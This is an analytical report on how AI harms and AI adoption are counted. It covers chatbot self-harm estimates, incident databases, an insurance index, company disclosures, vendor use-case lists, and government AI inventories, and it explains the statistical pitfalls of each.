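Mengesha and colleagues work through five questions and label three "unclassifiable". One of the three concerns AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. In the best data they could find, breaches at firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50, while breaches in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches involved firms of unknown size, so even the direction of the trend among large firms is unclear. Exposure is even harder to estimate, because attackers don't report failed attempts. Leaving the question unclassified is surely better than reporting that breaches at large firms fell by 57%.

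### Chatbots and self-harm

The most detailed example is about conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues ask in how many of these conversations an AI system encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

They had a language model search AIID for matching incidents. It found two in 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 in 2025:

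- six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts
- three safety tests that had drawn harmful answers from chatbots
- three composite stories, which described a general pattern instead of one event.

The model also estimated how many harms each incident contained. Its total was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from two composite stories. One was about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Neither the number of users nor the number of characters measures how many harms occurred, because a user in distress may get a good answer, and the number of characters doesn't show how many conversations people had with them.

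Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their main estimates from other sources:

1. They estimated weekly US users of all chatbots from ChatGPT's user numbers and market share. The figure rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to all chatbots in both years.
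3. From OpenAI's evaluations, they estimated that its models gave undesired responses in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| With an undesired response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | Down 44% |

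They classify the trajectory as mitigating, with medium confidence. More conversations went badly, but a smaller share of them did.

The entire fall in harm per conversation comes from OpenAI's evaluations of its own models. Other chatbots may not have improved as much, and OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years. The evaluations also used "challenging" conversations, which probably have higher failure rates than ordinary ones, so the totals in the millions are probably too high. The trend is more believable than the totals if OpenAI tested every model the same way.

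Yearly totals also don't show how harm changed during 2025. On the same assumptions, about 31,000 conversations a week went badly in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%), and about 29,000 in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). The weekly number was roughly back to its starting level by the end of 2025, even though the total for that year was much higher than for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

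The calculation allowed for the possibility that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. It used many random values drawn from those ranges. The final weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

With these inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the draws, rises in about 14%, and changes by less than about 5% in the rest. The method treats only the difference between 82% and 14%, about 68%, as classifiable, and divides it between mitigating and escalating in their original proportions. The 58.6% is the share this assigns to mitigating, not the probability that harm per conversation fell. This makes the result more cautious, which is reasonable because the factors of 2 and 1.5 are rough judgements.

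### Are recorded incidents a safe minimum?

Mengesha and colleagues treat the harm recorded in incident databases as a lower bound on true harm. They accept that a database may overcount some incidents, but think so many others go unreported that the total is still a reasonable minimum.

The total in an incident database is often lower than the true number of cases, but not always. Suppose 100 people suffer a certain harm, and a database covers only 30 of the cases but has four records for each. Its total of 120 is higher than the true number, even though 70 cases are missing.

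The self-harm search shows that records can far outnumber the individual cases they document, so a count of records is not a reliable minimum for the number of cases. In AIM, Mengesha and colleagues found eight matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composite stories and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Laboratory tests can inflate incident counts even when the records are accurate. If a researcher poses as a troubled teenager and a chatbot gives dangerous advice, no teenager has been harmed. The test is good evidence of how the chatbot can behave, but not of how often real users get the same advice, and 50 more tests could produce 50 more "incidents". Tests belong in a separate count, or in an estimate of harm per use if the researchers also report how many conversations they tried.

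Without the tests and composite stories, the AIID matches rise from two to six instead of from two to 12. That threefold increase is about the same as the estimated growth in exposure, but it doesn't show that the risk of the most serious outcomes stayed constant, because numbers this small can triple by chance. The search tool's rule is not to report a trend if either year has fewer than three matches, and 2024 had two.

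The count is also less reliable as a minimum because AIID includes allegations that a court may later reject. Even two careful lists can disagree. For wrongful arrests after a facial recognition error, the AIID search found six incidents in 2022 and six in 2024, while the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, had documented two in each of those years. The group may have missed some cases, or the search may have included incidents that didn't qualify, so two a year is the safer minimum until someone reads the records.

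To get a defensible lower bound, an analyst should count each real event once, leave out tests and general stories, and include only cases with good evidence that the AI contributed to the harm. If one record covers many victims, they should use the smallest well-supported number. For deepfake investment scams in 2025, AIID's 21 matches gave a range of 23 to 970,166 victims, and only 23 could serve as a minimum.

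An inflated minimum raises the estimate of harm, because the method rules out any value below the minimum. The effect is small in the self-harm case, where even a minimum of 110,025 is far below the main estimate of 4 million. It is larger when the minimum is close to the main estimate.

### An insurance index

Insurers need to know whether AI is becoming safer to cover. In the report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues tried to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. They compared two indexes, each set to 1 in 2023.

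The incident index averages four series: AIID incidents involving generative AI, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures, and Anthropic's disclosures (of banned accounts, for example). The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on AI models, which counts double. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

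Dividing incidents by use adjusts for exposure, but the result is still harm per use multiplied by the chance that a harm is recorded. The 80% fall could therefore mean that AI became safer, that people recorded a smaller share of its failures, or both. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting in AIID is growing as AI failures become routine, which would exaggerate the improvement. Other biases would understate it, because companies that spend more on detection find more violations, and their figures include harms they prevented.

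To test the result, Trout and colleagues recalculated it leaving out one series at a time, and then each pair of series. Incidents per unit of use fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The result doesn't depend on any single source, but the test can't rule out a bias that affects most of the sources at once.

The one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller fall. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 and ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%, while the combined index fell by an average of 56% a year. Better detection at OpenAI may account for some of the gap, but the gap is still a good reason not to quote the 80% figure as a measure of safety.

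Trout and colleagues claim only that use is growing much faster than incidents. They warn that three yearly figures are too few for a statistical trend, and that the index doesn't measure the size of losses. They believe the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025, so leaving out the size of losses is a serious gap for an insurer.

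### Incidents and company filings

Some questions can be answered without data on exposure. US-listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI went on to cause.

The researchers took records from AIID, AIM and the AIAAIC Repository, removed AIM reports that described no actual harm, and merged records of the same event. That left 9,001 incidents. For 1,901 of them, they could compare the company's filings before and after the event, using 24 types of risk:

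| The company disclosed this type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

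The overall 50% depends partly on how closely a warning must match an event. The share that companies never disclosed falls to 42% with seven broad risk categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts. The 50% also depends on which incidents the databases contain. If journalists wrote more about system failures and less about harm to society, it would fall even if no company changed its filings. The contrast between 67% and 2% is more reliable because it compares the kinds of harm separately.

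For 865 of the 1,901 incidents, the researchers had only the date in the database, not the date the harm began. If a company added a warning between those two dates, it would wrongly count as a disclosure made before the harm. The researchers report that their results hold with either kind of date.

### What compulsory reporting adds

If companies had to report incidents, the chance of recording would depend less on journalists. Existing rules are narrow, however, and few of the reports reach the public:

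| Rule | Who must report what | Are the reports public? | Does it give the public exposure figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash reporting order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles report certain crashes | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", report serious incidents to authorities | No duty to publish | No |
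| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced AI report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No duty to publish | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California | No duty to publish | No |

The EU rules have the widest scope of the AI laws discussed here, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the reports go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine them. The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after release, so companies may well collect the exposure data that researchers lack, although the Act doesn't specify how to analyse it.

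The US crash reports come closest to supporting an accident rate. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes that caused certain kinds of damage or injury if an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 relevant reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Two companies may report the same crash, so even these data can contain duplicates.

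The reports don't include the total miles driven, so Mengesha and colleagues used an industry association's estimates and milestones that Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, had announced on social media. They estimated about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The rate of reported crashes fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles, and they give "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

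The 2025 figure is uncertain. To estimate the whole industry's miles from Waymo's, Mengesha and colleagues used two estimates of Waymo's share, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. But using a share of crashes as a share of miles assumes that Waymo crashes about as often per mile as its competitors, which an accident rate should help us find out. With the 49% alone, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and with the 68% alone, about 7.5. Both are below the earlier rate of 9.4, so the rate still fell, but the size of the drop is very uncertain.

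*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* argues that the most direct way to get such figures is to work with the organisations that run the AI. They can log the total number of uses along with near misses, which aviation records through a confidential reporting system. Governments could also require exposure figures in new reporting rules. In November 2026, Australia announced an AI regulator that will require companies to report incidents quickly. Unless companies also have to report how much people use their systems, researchers there will have the same problem as those who now estimate robotaxi mileage from social media posts.

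## Commercial and third-party catalogues of AI use

Google's running list of customer projects grew from 101 entries in April 2024 to 1,302 in April 2026. Google decides how many customer stories to publish, so the list could grow just as fast if its marketing staff wrote more of them. The growth therefore does not prove the claim by Renner and Chaban (2024), in *1,302 real-world gen AI use cases from the world's leading organizations*, that we are in "the era of the agentic enterprise", in which companies let AI carry out tasks on its own.

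### Who compiles the catalogues and who pays

Vendors fund lists of their own customers as marketing. Google Cloud's president of global revenue has one of the two bylines on Google's list. The closest equivalent to that list is Microsoft's *AI-powered success* (2025), which has more than 1,000 stories.

Directories of AI tools list products instead of users, and often earn money from advertising or paid listings. They show buyers what is on sale, but even a directory of 10,000 tools doesn't show how many people use them. Analysts and investors also have databases, usually for paying clients.

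The European Commission's Public Sector Tech Watch also collects examples of AI, blockchain and other new technologies in European public administration. *Adoption of AI, Blockchain and other emerging technologies* (Brizuela, Montino and colleagues, 2024) analysed its 1,617 cases, of which 1,295 involved AI. The Commission pays contractors to do much of the collecting, mainly from academic papers, official documents and press reports.

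| | Google | Microsoft | Public Sector Tech Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,302 entries in April 2026 | More than 1,000 | 1,617 cases in May 2024 |
| What gets in | Customers that Google chooses | Customers that Microsoft chooses | Uses by European public bodies, with a public source |
| Updates | New editions from time to time | Published in July 2025, last changed in May 2026 | New cases every month, existing ones checked every six months |
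| Field for the stage of the project | No | No | Yes |

The introductions to the two vendor lists don't explain how a customer qualifies or when an entry is removed. The Tech Watch rules are clearer, but it is hard to tell how closely staff follow them. The record for the Joint Research Centre's *Public Sector Tech Watch latest dataset of selected cases* (2023) lists the update frequency as monthly and the date of the last change as April 2024. The data may be newer than the record, so users should check the dates inside the file.

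Catalogues also draw on one another. *AI projects in the public sector*, an international census from Politecnico di Milano, cross-checked its data against Tech Watch. The Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University in South Africa built its own catalogue on Tech Watch data. The entries for a project that appears in all three may therefore rest on a single press report, so the overlap between the catalogues can't show how many projects all three have missed.

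### What gets into a vendor's list

Suppose 100 companies try an AI assistant and 30 keep it. If the vendor publishes 20 stories, all from those 30, readers see 20 successes out of 20, although the real success rate was 30%. Checking the stories wouldn't reveal this gap, because all of them could be true. Microsoft was fairly open about this kind of selection in an earlier edition of its list, where it called the entries "our favorite real-life examples".

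A few entries include less flattering figures. The state of Maryland gave nearly 43,000 employees access to Google's Gemini, and 12,500 of them (29%) are active users. At the energy company BKW, 8% of staff were actively using its new AI platform within two months. By contrast, Microsoft's list reports that the asset manager BlackRock bought more than 24,000 Copilot licences, but not how many employees use them.

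Both vendors count plans as uses. One of the 301 entries Google added in April 2026 is about the clothing company Gap, which "plans to use AI tools". In Microsoft's list, the savings platform Flagstone "is exploring" several products, Barclays "decided to integrate" Copilot into a staff tool, and Aztec Group was testing Copilot with 300 employees. One entry in Microsoft's *How real-world businesses are transforming with AI* (2024) was about two consultancies, Accenture and Avanade, launching a service to help other companies adopt Copilot.

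The number of entries also overstates the number of customers. Google lists Best Buy at least four times, each for a different use (review summaries, a gift finder, a shopping assistant and call summaries). Other entries look more like duplicates. Zapia, a shopping assistant for Latin America, appears once under its developer's name and once under its own. Both entries include the same "over 90% positive user feedback", but one credits Anthropic's Claude models and the other credits Gemini.

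Microsoft lists the Commonwealth Bank of Australia twice in a row, for different tools, and misspells its name the second time, so a program that counts exact names would count it as two banks.

Some entries in Google's list of generative AI uses don't describe AI. The entries for Routematic, a transport company, and TRIAL, a Japanese retailer, are about moving computer systems to Google's cloud. The one for OK Corporation, a supermarket chain, is about an app for membership cards. These companies may well use AI elsewhere, but the entries as written don't belong in the list.

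Google seems to remove few entries from its list. Before the April 2026 edition, Google Cloud advertised 1,001 entries, and adding the 301 new ones gives exactly 1,302. If these numbers are right, Google removed no entries, although it may have rewritten some. In December 2024, TelecomTalk published a copy of the list that still listed a Best Buy virtual assistant as due to launch "this summer". The 2026 edition describes a Best Buy assistant that is already helping shoppers, so the launch seems to have happened, but for months readers had no way to tell whether it had.

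Neither vendor's list comes with an independent audit. These examples show that each kind of error occurs, but they can't provide an error rate.

### How Public Sector Tech Watch finds its cases

Veneziano and Gerli (2025), in *Mapping the use of emerging technologies within the public sector*, interviewed nine people who had worked on Tech Watch or its predecessors, five from EU institutions and four from contractors. They describe the pressures on the people who write the entries, but they didn't check the entries themselves.

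One Commission interviewee recalled that the team accepted almost any case in the early days because it had so few. Staff now ask for a link or other proof. One contractor described finding a set number of cases as "a contractual obligation", and Veneziano and Gerli see a risk that contractors will put quantity before quality.

The catalogue's figures on benefits are largely forecasts by the people who run it. Brizuela and colleagues report that 79% of the projects that serve government itself achieve better processes and systems. But according to a Tech Watch document that Veneziano and Gerli quote, the team bases such assessments mostly on "informed projections and expectations", because many projects are too new for a formal evaluation.

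Brizuela and colleagues also warn that the cases are not statistically representative and shouldn't be used to compare countries, so Germany's 192 cases and Spain's 108 don't show that Germany uses more AI. The number of projects starting each year falls after 2022, which they attribute mostly to gaps in collection. When a project's start date is unknown, they estimate it from the source's publication date, which could make some projects look newer than they are.

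Tech Watch records whether a project is in development, in a pilot, in use or abandoned, so users can separate working systems from experiments. A later Tech Watch report found that most generative AI in Europe's public sector was still at a pilot or exploratory stage, according to Regione Puglia's *Published a report on the use of Generative AI*. To learn this from the vendors' lists, a reader would have to research each entry.

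### A test for one entry

A reader can check a single entry with five questions:

1. Does it name the organisation that uses the AI?
2. Does it give a date?
3. Does it make clear whether the use is planned, in a pilot or deployed?
4. Has anyone besides the vendor and the customer confirmed it? A news story that only repeats a press release doesn't count.
5. Is there recent evidence that the AI is still running?

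Here are the results for four entries in Google's April 2026 list:

| Entry | Named user | Date | Stage given | Independent confirmation | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, unemployment appeals | The state, but not the agency | None | "Is using" | Of the project, but not of regular use | Rollout under way in March 2026 |
| Wendy's, drive-through orders | Yes | None | None | Yes | Apparently, in July 2026 |
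| McDonald's, restaurant technology | Yes | None | "Will leverage" | Only of projects that may be related | Unclear |
| NOAA and USAID, data analysis | Yes | None | "Using" | None, because the entry names no specific tool | Not at USAID |

**Nevada.** The tool analyses transcripts of appeal hearings and recommends decisions. Gizmodo reported that it looks up state unemployment law and earlier cases to do this. In September 2024, Fortune (2024) wrote that Nevada had been testing the tool for a few months and had signed a $1 million contract, but had not released a precise timeline. A Smart Cities Dive article nevertheless described Nevada as the first state to use such a system. In March 2026, AP (2026) reported that the state was rolling out the tool after delays caused by disappointing accuracy, and put the total cost at $2.6 million.

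This entry lacks the asterisk Google uses to mark new entries, so it was already among the earlier 1,001. Unless Google has since changed the wording, it described the tool as in use before the state had rolled it out. The entry may have become true by April 2026. It also leaves out whether the state will tell claimants that AI is processing their appeals. This matters a lot to claimants, and an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent points out that it is unclear.

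Google Cloud (2023) announced a pilot of Wendy's AI ordering system in May 2023. Wendy's writes in *Transforming the Ordering Experience* that a two-state pilot in 2024 had grown into a nationwide programme. In *Fast-food execs keep pushing for more AI systems*, Hong (2026) reported in July that Wendy's was still experimenting with AI ordering. The system is therefore real and was probably still running then, though these sources don't independently confirm how many restaurants have it. Google's claim that customers find the experience "enjoyable" is harder to accept, since Hong argues that customers still want humans.

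According to the entry, McDonald's will use "data, AI, and edge technologies" ("edge" means computing hardware inside the restaurants), but the entry names no particular tool. In 2026, PYMNTS reported that McDonald's was testing an AI ordering system called ArchIQ at five locations and that all its US restaurants were getting Google hardware. This fits the entry, which is too vague to show whether ArchIQ is the AI that Google meant.

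One Google entry names the US weather and ocean agency (NOAA) and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) as current users of Google's AI. The government dismantled USAID in 2025, so at least half of the entry was out of date when Google published the new edition.

These four entries are not a random sample, since three had enough news coverage to check and the fourth had an obvious problem. The results therefore can't be reliably generalized to the other 1,298.

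### When the AI doesn't exist

Companies have also claimed to use AI that they didn't have. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled charges against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, said both had told clients they were using AI in ways they were not. The firms agreed to pay $400,000 in total, Carrier Management (2024) reported. According to StoneTurn, a consultancy, the SEC described patterns of exaggeration, not just isolated statements.

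Later in 2024 the SEC settled with another adviser, its parent company, the company's chief executive and a board member. The charges included allegedly misleading statements about using AI for automated trading, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2024). In January 2025 the SEC extended its campaign to public companies by charging Presto Automation, which had been listed on the Nasdaq. The US government has used both criminal and civil law against such claims, according to Global Investigations Review (2025).

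These cases show that some companies misdescribe their AI even to clients and investors, where a false statement can bring a penalty. They don't show how common this is, because regulators choose which cases to pursue. They also concern companies' claims about themselves, whereas a vendor's list describes its customers. A customer can object to a false story, which offers some protection, but may also like the publicity. Velikodny (2026), in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, blames false claims partly on competitive pressure, which a vendor's customers also face.

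### What the catalogues are good for

The catalogues are a quick way to find examples. An official considering AI for benefit appeals could find Nevada in Google's list within minutes, then look up the news reports and learn about the accuracy problems. Tech Watch is better for this purpose because each case links to a fuller description. The Policy Innovation Lab used it this way, picking the tools that seemed most relevant to South Africa and adding others from around the world.

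Vendors' lists are also good evidence of what sellers want to promote. Google files every entry under one of six types of "agent", so Routematic's move to new servers appears under "Employee Agents". For the 2026 edition, Renner and Chaban's team uploaded the whole list to Gemini, asked it for the ten most notable trends, then chose and edited their five favourites. The first is a shift from AI assistants to teams of agents. Google had already chosen the customers, written the entries and labelled them all as agents before it asked Gemini for trends, so this one may reflect those choices, though companies may also be making the shift.

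## How registry errors reach policy decisions, and how to correct for them

In January 2026, two committees of the California Senate voted on SB 719, a bill to extend the state's yearly inventory of high-risk automated systems from 2029 to 2032. The corrections department had been using one such system, COMPAS, for at least a decade, but in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 719* (2026), staff told members that the inventory had found "zero instances" of high-risk systems in use or proposed.

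### A legislature told that no systems exist

The bill's author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, argued that the legislature needed to keep watch because of the "imminent adoption" of high-risk systems. The committees approved the bill 13–0 and 14–0. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 719* (2026) then repeated the finding to the full Senate, along with the inventory's 97% response rate. That rate may have made the reported zero look more reliable than it was, since it measures how many agencies replied, not whether they answered correctly.

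The count was too low, but a correct one probably wouldn't have changed those votes, because nobody voted against the bill and a list of systems already in use would have strengthened the case for it. The error did affect the senators' reasoning, because they were preparing for systems they thought the state had yet to adopt. The final bill did not extend the inventory. CalMatters' *SB 719* (2026) shows that it dealt with remote access to cars when it became law on 30 June.

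Cabaldon's other bill, SB 1248, would have stopped agencies from denying someone a benefit or licence solely because of an automated system's output. Staff were more sceptical this time. They referred to the "interesting results of the inventory" in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1248* (2026) and cited evidence from elsewhere, including a Dutch welfare fraud algorithm that discriminated by ethnicity and gender.

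The appropriations committee held the bill on 14 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1248* (2026), about a month before the state published its corrected list. It is unclear whether publishing the list earlier would have saved the bill. Of the six systems in use, only the unemployment fraud detector clearly affects the benefits and licences that the bill covered, so supporters would have gained just one good local example.

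### Estimating what a law will cost

The inventory also matters for estimating the cost of regulating automated systems, which depends on how many there are. AB 1018, a broader California bill, would regulate systems that make or assist important decisions in both government and business. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) reports what state bodies expected the bill to cost them.

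The corrections department reported that it used nothing it considered an automated decision system, so it expected no immediate costs. It then listed several risk assessment tools, including COMPAS and the California Static Risk Assessment, and warned of a "significant fiscal impact" if the bill applied to them. The following year, it reported those two tools to the state inventory as high-risk automated decision systems.

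The State Water Board seems to have made the opposite mistake. It thought the definition could cover Excel workbooks and estimated its costs in the millions of dollars a year. This broad reading raised the estimated cost, while another body's narrow reading lowered it, so the direction of the overall error is unclear.

Opponents of the bill used the estimates anyway. *Floor Alert* (2025), from the business lobby CalChamber, cited nearly $80 million in costs at four state bodies and hundreds of millions elsewhere. According to LAist's *Three bills would protect California workers from AI management*, the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the estimates surprised her because earlier reporting had suggested that the state made little use of such systems.

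A perfect inventory would have settled only part of this dispute. About $66 million of the $80 million seems to come from the University of California's health system, which the inventory law doesn't cover. The Senate appropriations committee passed the bill 5–2 despite the expected costs, so a better count probably wouldn't have changed that vote.

Staff couldn't estimate the state's own costs for another bill, SB 7, which would have made employers tell workers before using AI in decisions such as pay and hiring. LAist reported that the state didn't know how many such systems its agencies had. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses, which a better inventory wouldn't have resolved.

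### Safeguards that depend on a label

In the US federal government, a wrong entry can affect people more directly. If an agency wrongly decides that a tool is not high-impact, people lose safeguards such as a way to appeal. Correcting that decision would immediately change the agency's duties.

Brookings found 32 uses that lost the top risk label between 2024 and 2025. Nine were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. One of the 32 is a machine learning tool that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. Some of these changes may be correct, but the FBI tool's label deserves a careful check because if the tool ranks a real threat too low, nobody may look at it in time.

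Even a use correctly labeled "high-impact" may not get every safeguard, because an agency's chief AI officer can waive one after deciding in writing that it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. Under OMB's 2025 guidance, the agency must report the waiver within 30 days and publish a summary with the reasons. If the agency has withheld the use itself from the public list, it must still publish the number of such uses with waivers. Labeling a use "not high-impact" requires none of these steps, so it is a much less visible way to avoid a safeguard.

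### Growth in entries read as growth in use

Government Executive treated the 105% rise in federal entries as a sign of the government's "continued appetite to acquire" advanced AI. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) also reported that the number had more than doubled. Both measured growth from the incomplete 2024 total. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* used the revised total and more fairly attributed the growth to both wider reporting and wider deployment.

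Global Government Forum made two further mistakes that are easy to repeat. It called all 447 entries from the health department "active", although the total covers every life-cycle stage. It also reported that 1,818 of the 3,611 federal entries were deployed or in pilots. AI Analytics counted 1,040 deployed uses and 440 pilots in OMB's file, or 1,480 together. The difference of 338 equals the number of entries without a recognised stage. Whoever calculated the 1,818 probably subtracted the planned and retired uses from the total and assumed the rest were running.

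Careful researchers face the same problem. Brookings warns that clearer reporting rules explain some of the growth, but it also concludes that large agencies are expanding their use of AI more aggressively than others, partly because their share of entries rose from 69% to 76% in a year. NASA must be one of those large agencies, because Brookings says five of them hold over half of the entries, and no five agencies do unless NASA is one of them. Without NASA, which attributed its jump in entries to newly reported research, the large agencies' share still rises, but only from 69% to about 73%, roughly half the increase.

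OMB states on the page for its *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* that the collection "demonstrates American leadership in AI". A count of entries can't support that claim, because it doesn't measure how well the tools work or how other countries compare.

These readings overstate growth, but it is hard to name a decision that a lower figure would have reversed. The White House told agencies in 2025 to adopt AI faster, a year before OMB published the combined file.

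Incident totals can mislead in a similar way, though their effect on a particular decision is also difficult to trace. In the index that Trout, Koyejo and colleagues built, recorded incidents rose while incidents per unit of use fell. An insurer that used the total to price coverage for each use would raise the price, whereas the rate would lead it to cut the price. A policy paper can cite a rising total as a reason to give people somewhere to report harm, but not as proof that AI is becoming more dangerous to use.

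### What the chatbot figure rests on

Officials have long meant the inventories to guide policy. In 2023 Michael Kratsios, a former White House chief technology officer, told a House hearing that requirements like these were foundations for later regulation, according to FedScoop's *Policy experts see missing pieces in agencies’ AI use case disclosures*. In April 2026 Eric Ueland of OMB said that over three quarters of large agencies, meaning the 24 that the Chief Financial Officers Act covers, had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The remarks that FedScoop quoted don't include a source for the figure, but it probably comes from the form on which agencies certify common commercial uses of AI.

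The form in the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) has a row for each task, such as drafting documents, with a yes or no, the product's name and an "Estimated # of Licenses/Users". For Microsoft's Copilot, the commission gives this estimate as a range, 1–100. *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), a data file from OSHRC, a small workplace safety agency, uses the same range.

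An agency can have many more licences than users. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft to Offer US Over $6b in Savings on Cloud Services* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Microsoft agreed to offer Copilot free for up to a year to millions of existing government users. An agency could therefore have 10,000 licences before many of its staff had tried the product. In Maryland's state government, 29% of employees with access to Google's Gemini actively used it. At that rate, 10,000 licences would mean 2,900 active users.

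The form also makes double counting easy. The trade commission lists Copilot separately for meetings, emails and drafting, each with 1–100 licences or users. These entries probably cover many of the same people, so an analyst shouldn't add the figures together.

Agency size is another reason for caution. More than three quarters of 24 agencies is at least 19, or at least 17 without the exempt Defense Department and the dismantled Agency for International Development. But Brookings counts only 13 agencies in the 2025 inventory with more than 15,000 employees. Even with the Defense Department added, at least four smaller agencies would each have had to give a chatbot to about two thirds of their staff or more. That is possible, but agencies could reach the threshold more easily if some of them counted contractors or unused licences.

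The figure is therefore better evidence of access than of use. Some decisions depend on access. OMB would need security rules and training for chatbots even if they had reached 10,000 employees at half as many agencies. Supporting a claim about time saved would require records of how often staff use the tools and what they use them for.

### A check that doesn't depend on agencies

Researchers can also look for signs of AI use without asking the government. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on 3,068 public documents from ten US and Chinese sources linked to government. The average share of text it flagged in the US sources rose from almost nothing in 2021 to 5% in 2026, with a 95% range of 1% to 11%.

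The two US sources with the highest scores were an army journal and news from the research agency DARPA. Both belong to the Defense Department, which doesn't have to publish an inventory. But the detector found no sign of AI in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, when it checked documents about AI, even though many agencies had chatbots by then. So a positive result can suggest where to look, but a zero is only weak evidence that an agency doesn't use AI. Detectors also make mistakes. Pangram partly funded the study through a grant.

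### Correcting a count with an audited sample

Checking a random sample of entries is a more direct way to correct a registry's labels. SB 1248 would have let California agencies review a statistically valid sample of their systems' outputs, and the same method works for inventory entries.

Suppose a registry has 1,000 entries and labels 400 of them as deployed. An auditor draws 100 at random from those 400 and another 100 from the remaining 600, then checks activity logs or asks staff whether each tool is in use.

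| Label in the registry | Entries | Checked | Found in use | Estimated number in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 400 | 100 | 80% | 320 |
| Anything else | 600 | 100 | 10% | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | | 380 |

The estimate is 400 × 0.8 + 600 × 0.1 = 380. Another random sample would give a slightly different answer, and the standard error measures how much such answers typically vary. For each group, the auditor squares the number of entries, multiplies by the share in use and the share not in use, and divides by the number checked:

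- Deployed: 400² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100 = 256
- Anything else: 600² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100 = 324

**standard error = √(256 + 324) = √580 ≈ 24.1**

The 95% range is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 380 ± 47, which is about 333 to 427. This range is slightly too wide because the formula doesn't account for the auditor having checked a sizeable part of each group. Correcting for that narrows it to about 338 to 422.

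The corrected total is only about 20 below the registry's figure of 400 because two errors nearly cancel out. About 80 of the tools labelled deployed are not in use, and about 60 of the tools not labelled deployed are, so roughly 140 labels are wrong.

The example also shows why an auditor has to check both groups. Someone who checked only the entries labelled deployed would remove 80, miss the other 60, and arrive at 320. California's technology department did something similar when it interviewed only the agencies that had reported high-risk systems.

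Some owners won't reply, especially after staff cuts. Suppose that 10 of the 20 tools in the deployed group that seemed not to be in use were counted that way only because their owners didn't answer the auditor's email. The number in use in that group could then be from 320 to 360, before allowing for sampling error. The auditor should report that range instead of counting non-replies as tools not in use.

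Measuring growth takes more checking than measuring a total. If a second audit a year later gave 450 with the same standard error, the estimated increase would be 70, with a standard error of √(580 + 580), or about 34. The 95% range would be about 3 to 137. Use has probably grown, but the range is too wide to tell whether it grew a little or a lot. Larger samples would narrow it.

None of this corrects for missing entries, because an auditor can't sample a use that isn't in the registry. The 380 is an estimate of how many *listed* tools are in use. If the registry covered 70% of the tools in use, the true number would be 380 ÷ 0.7, or about 543. The 70% has to be estimated using data from outside the registry, such as a list of tools compiled from contracts, and is usually much less certain than the estimate from the sample.

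### How to cite a registry figure

Anyone who quotes a registry figure should give five things with it:

- **The release date.** Agencies and OMB revise their files, so the same year can have several totals.
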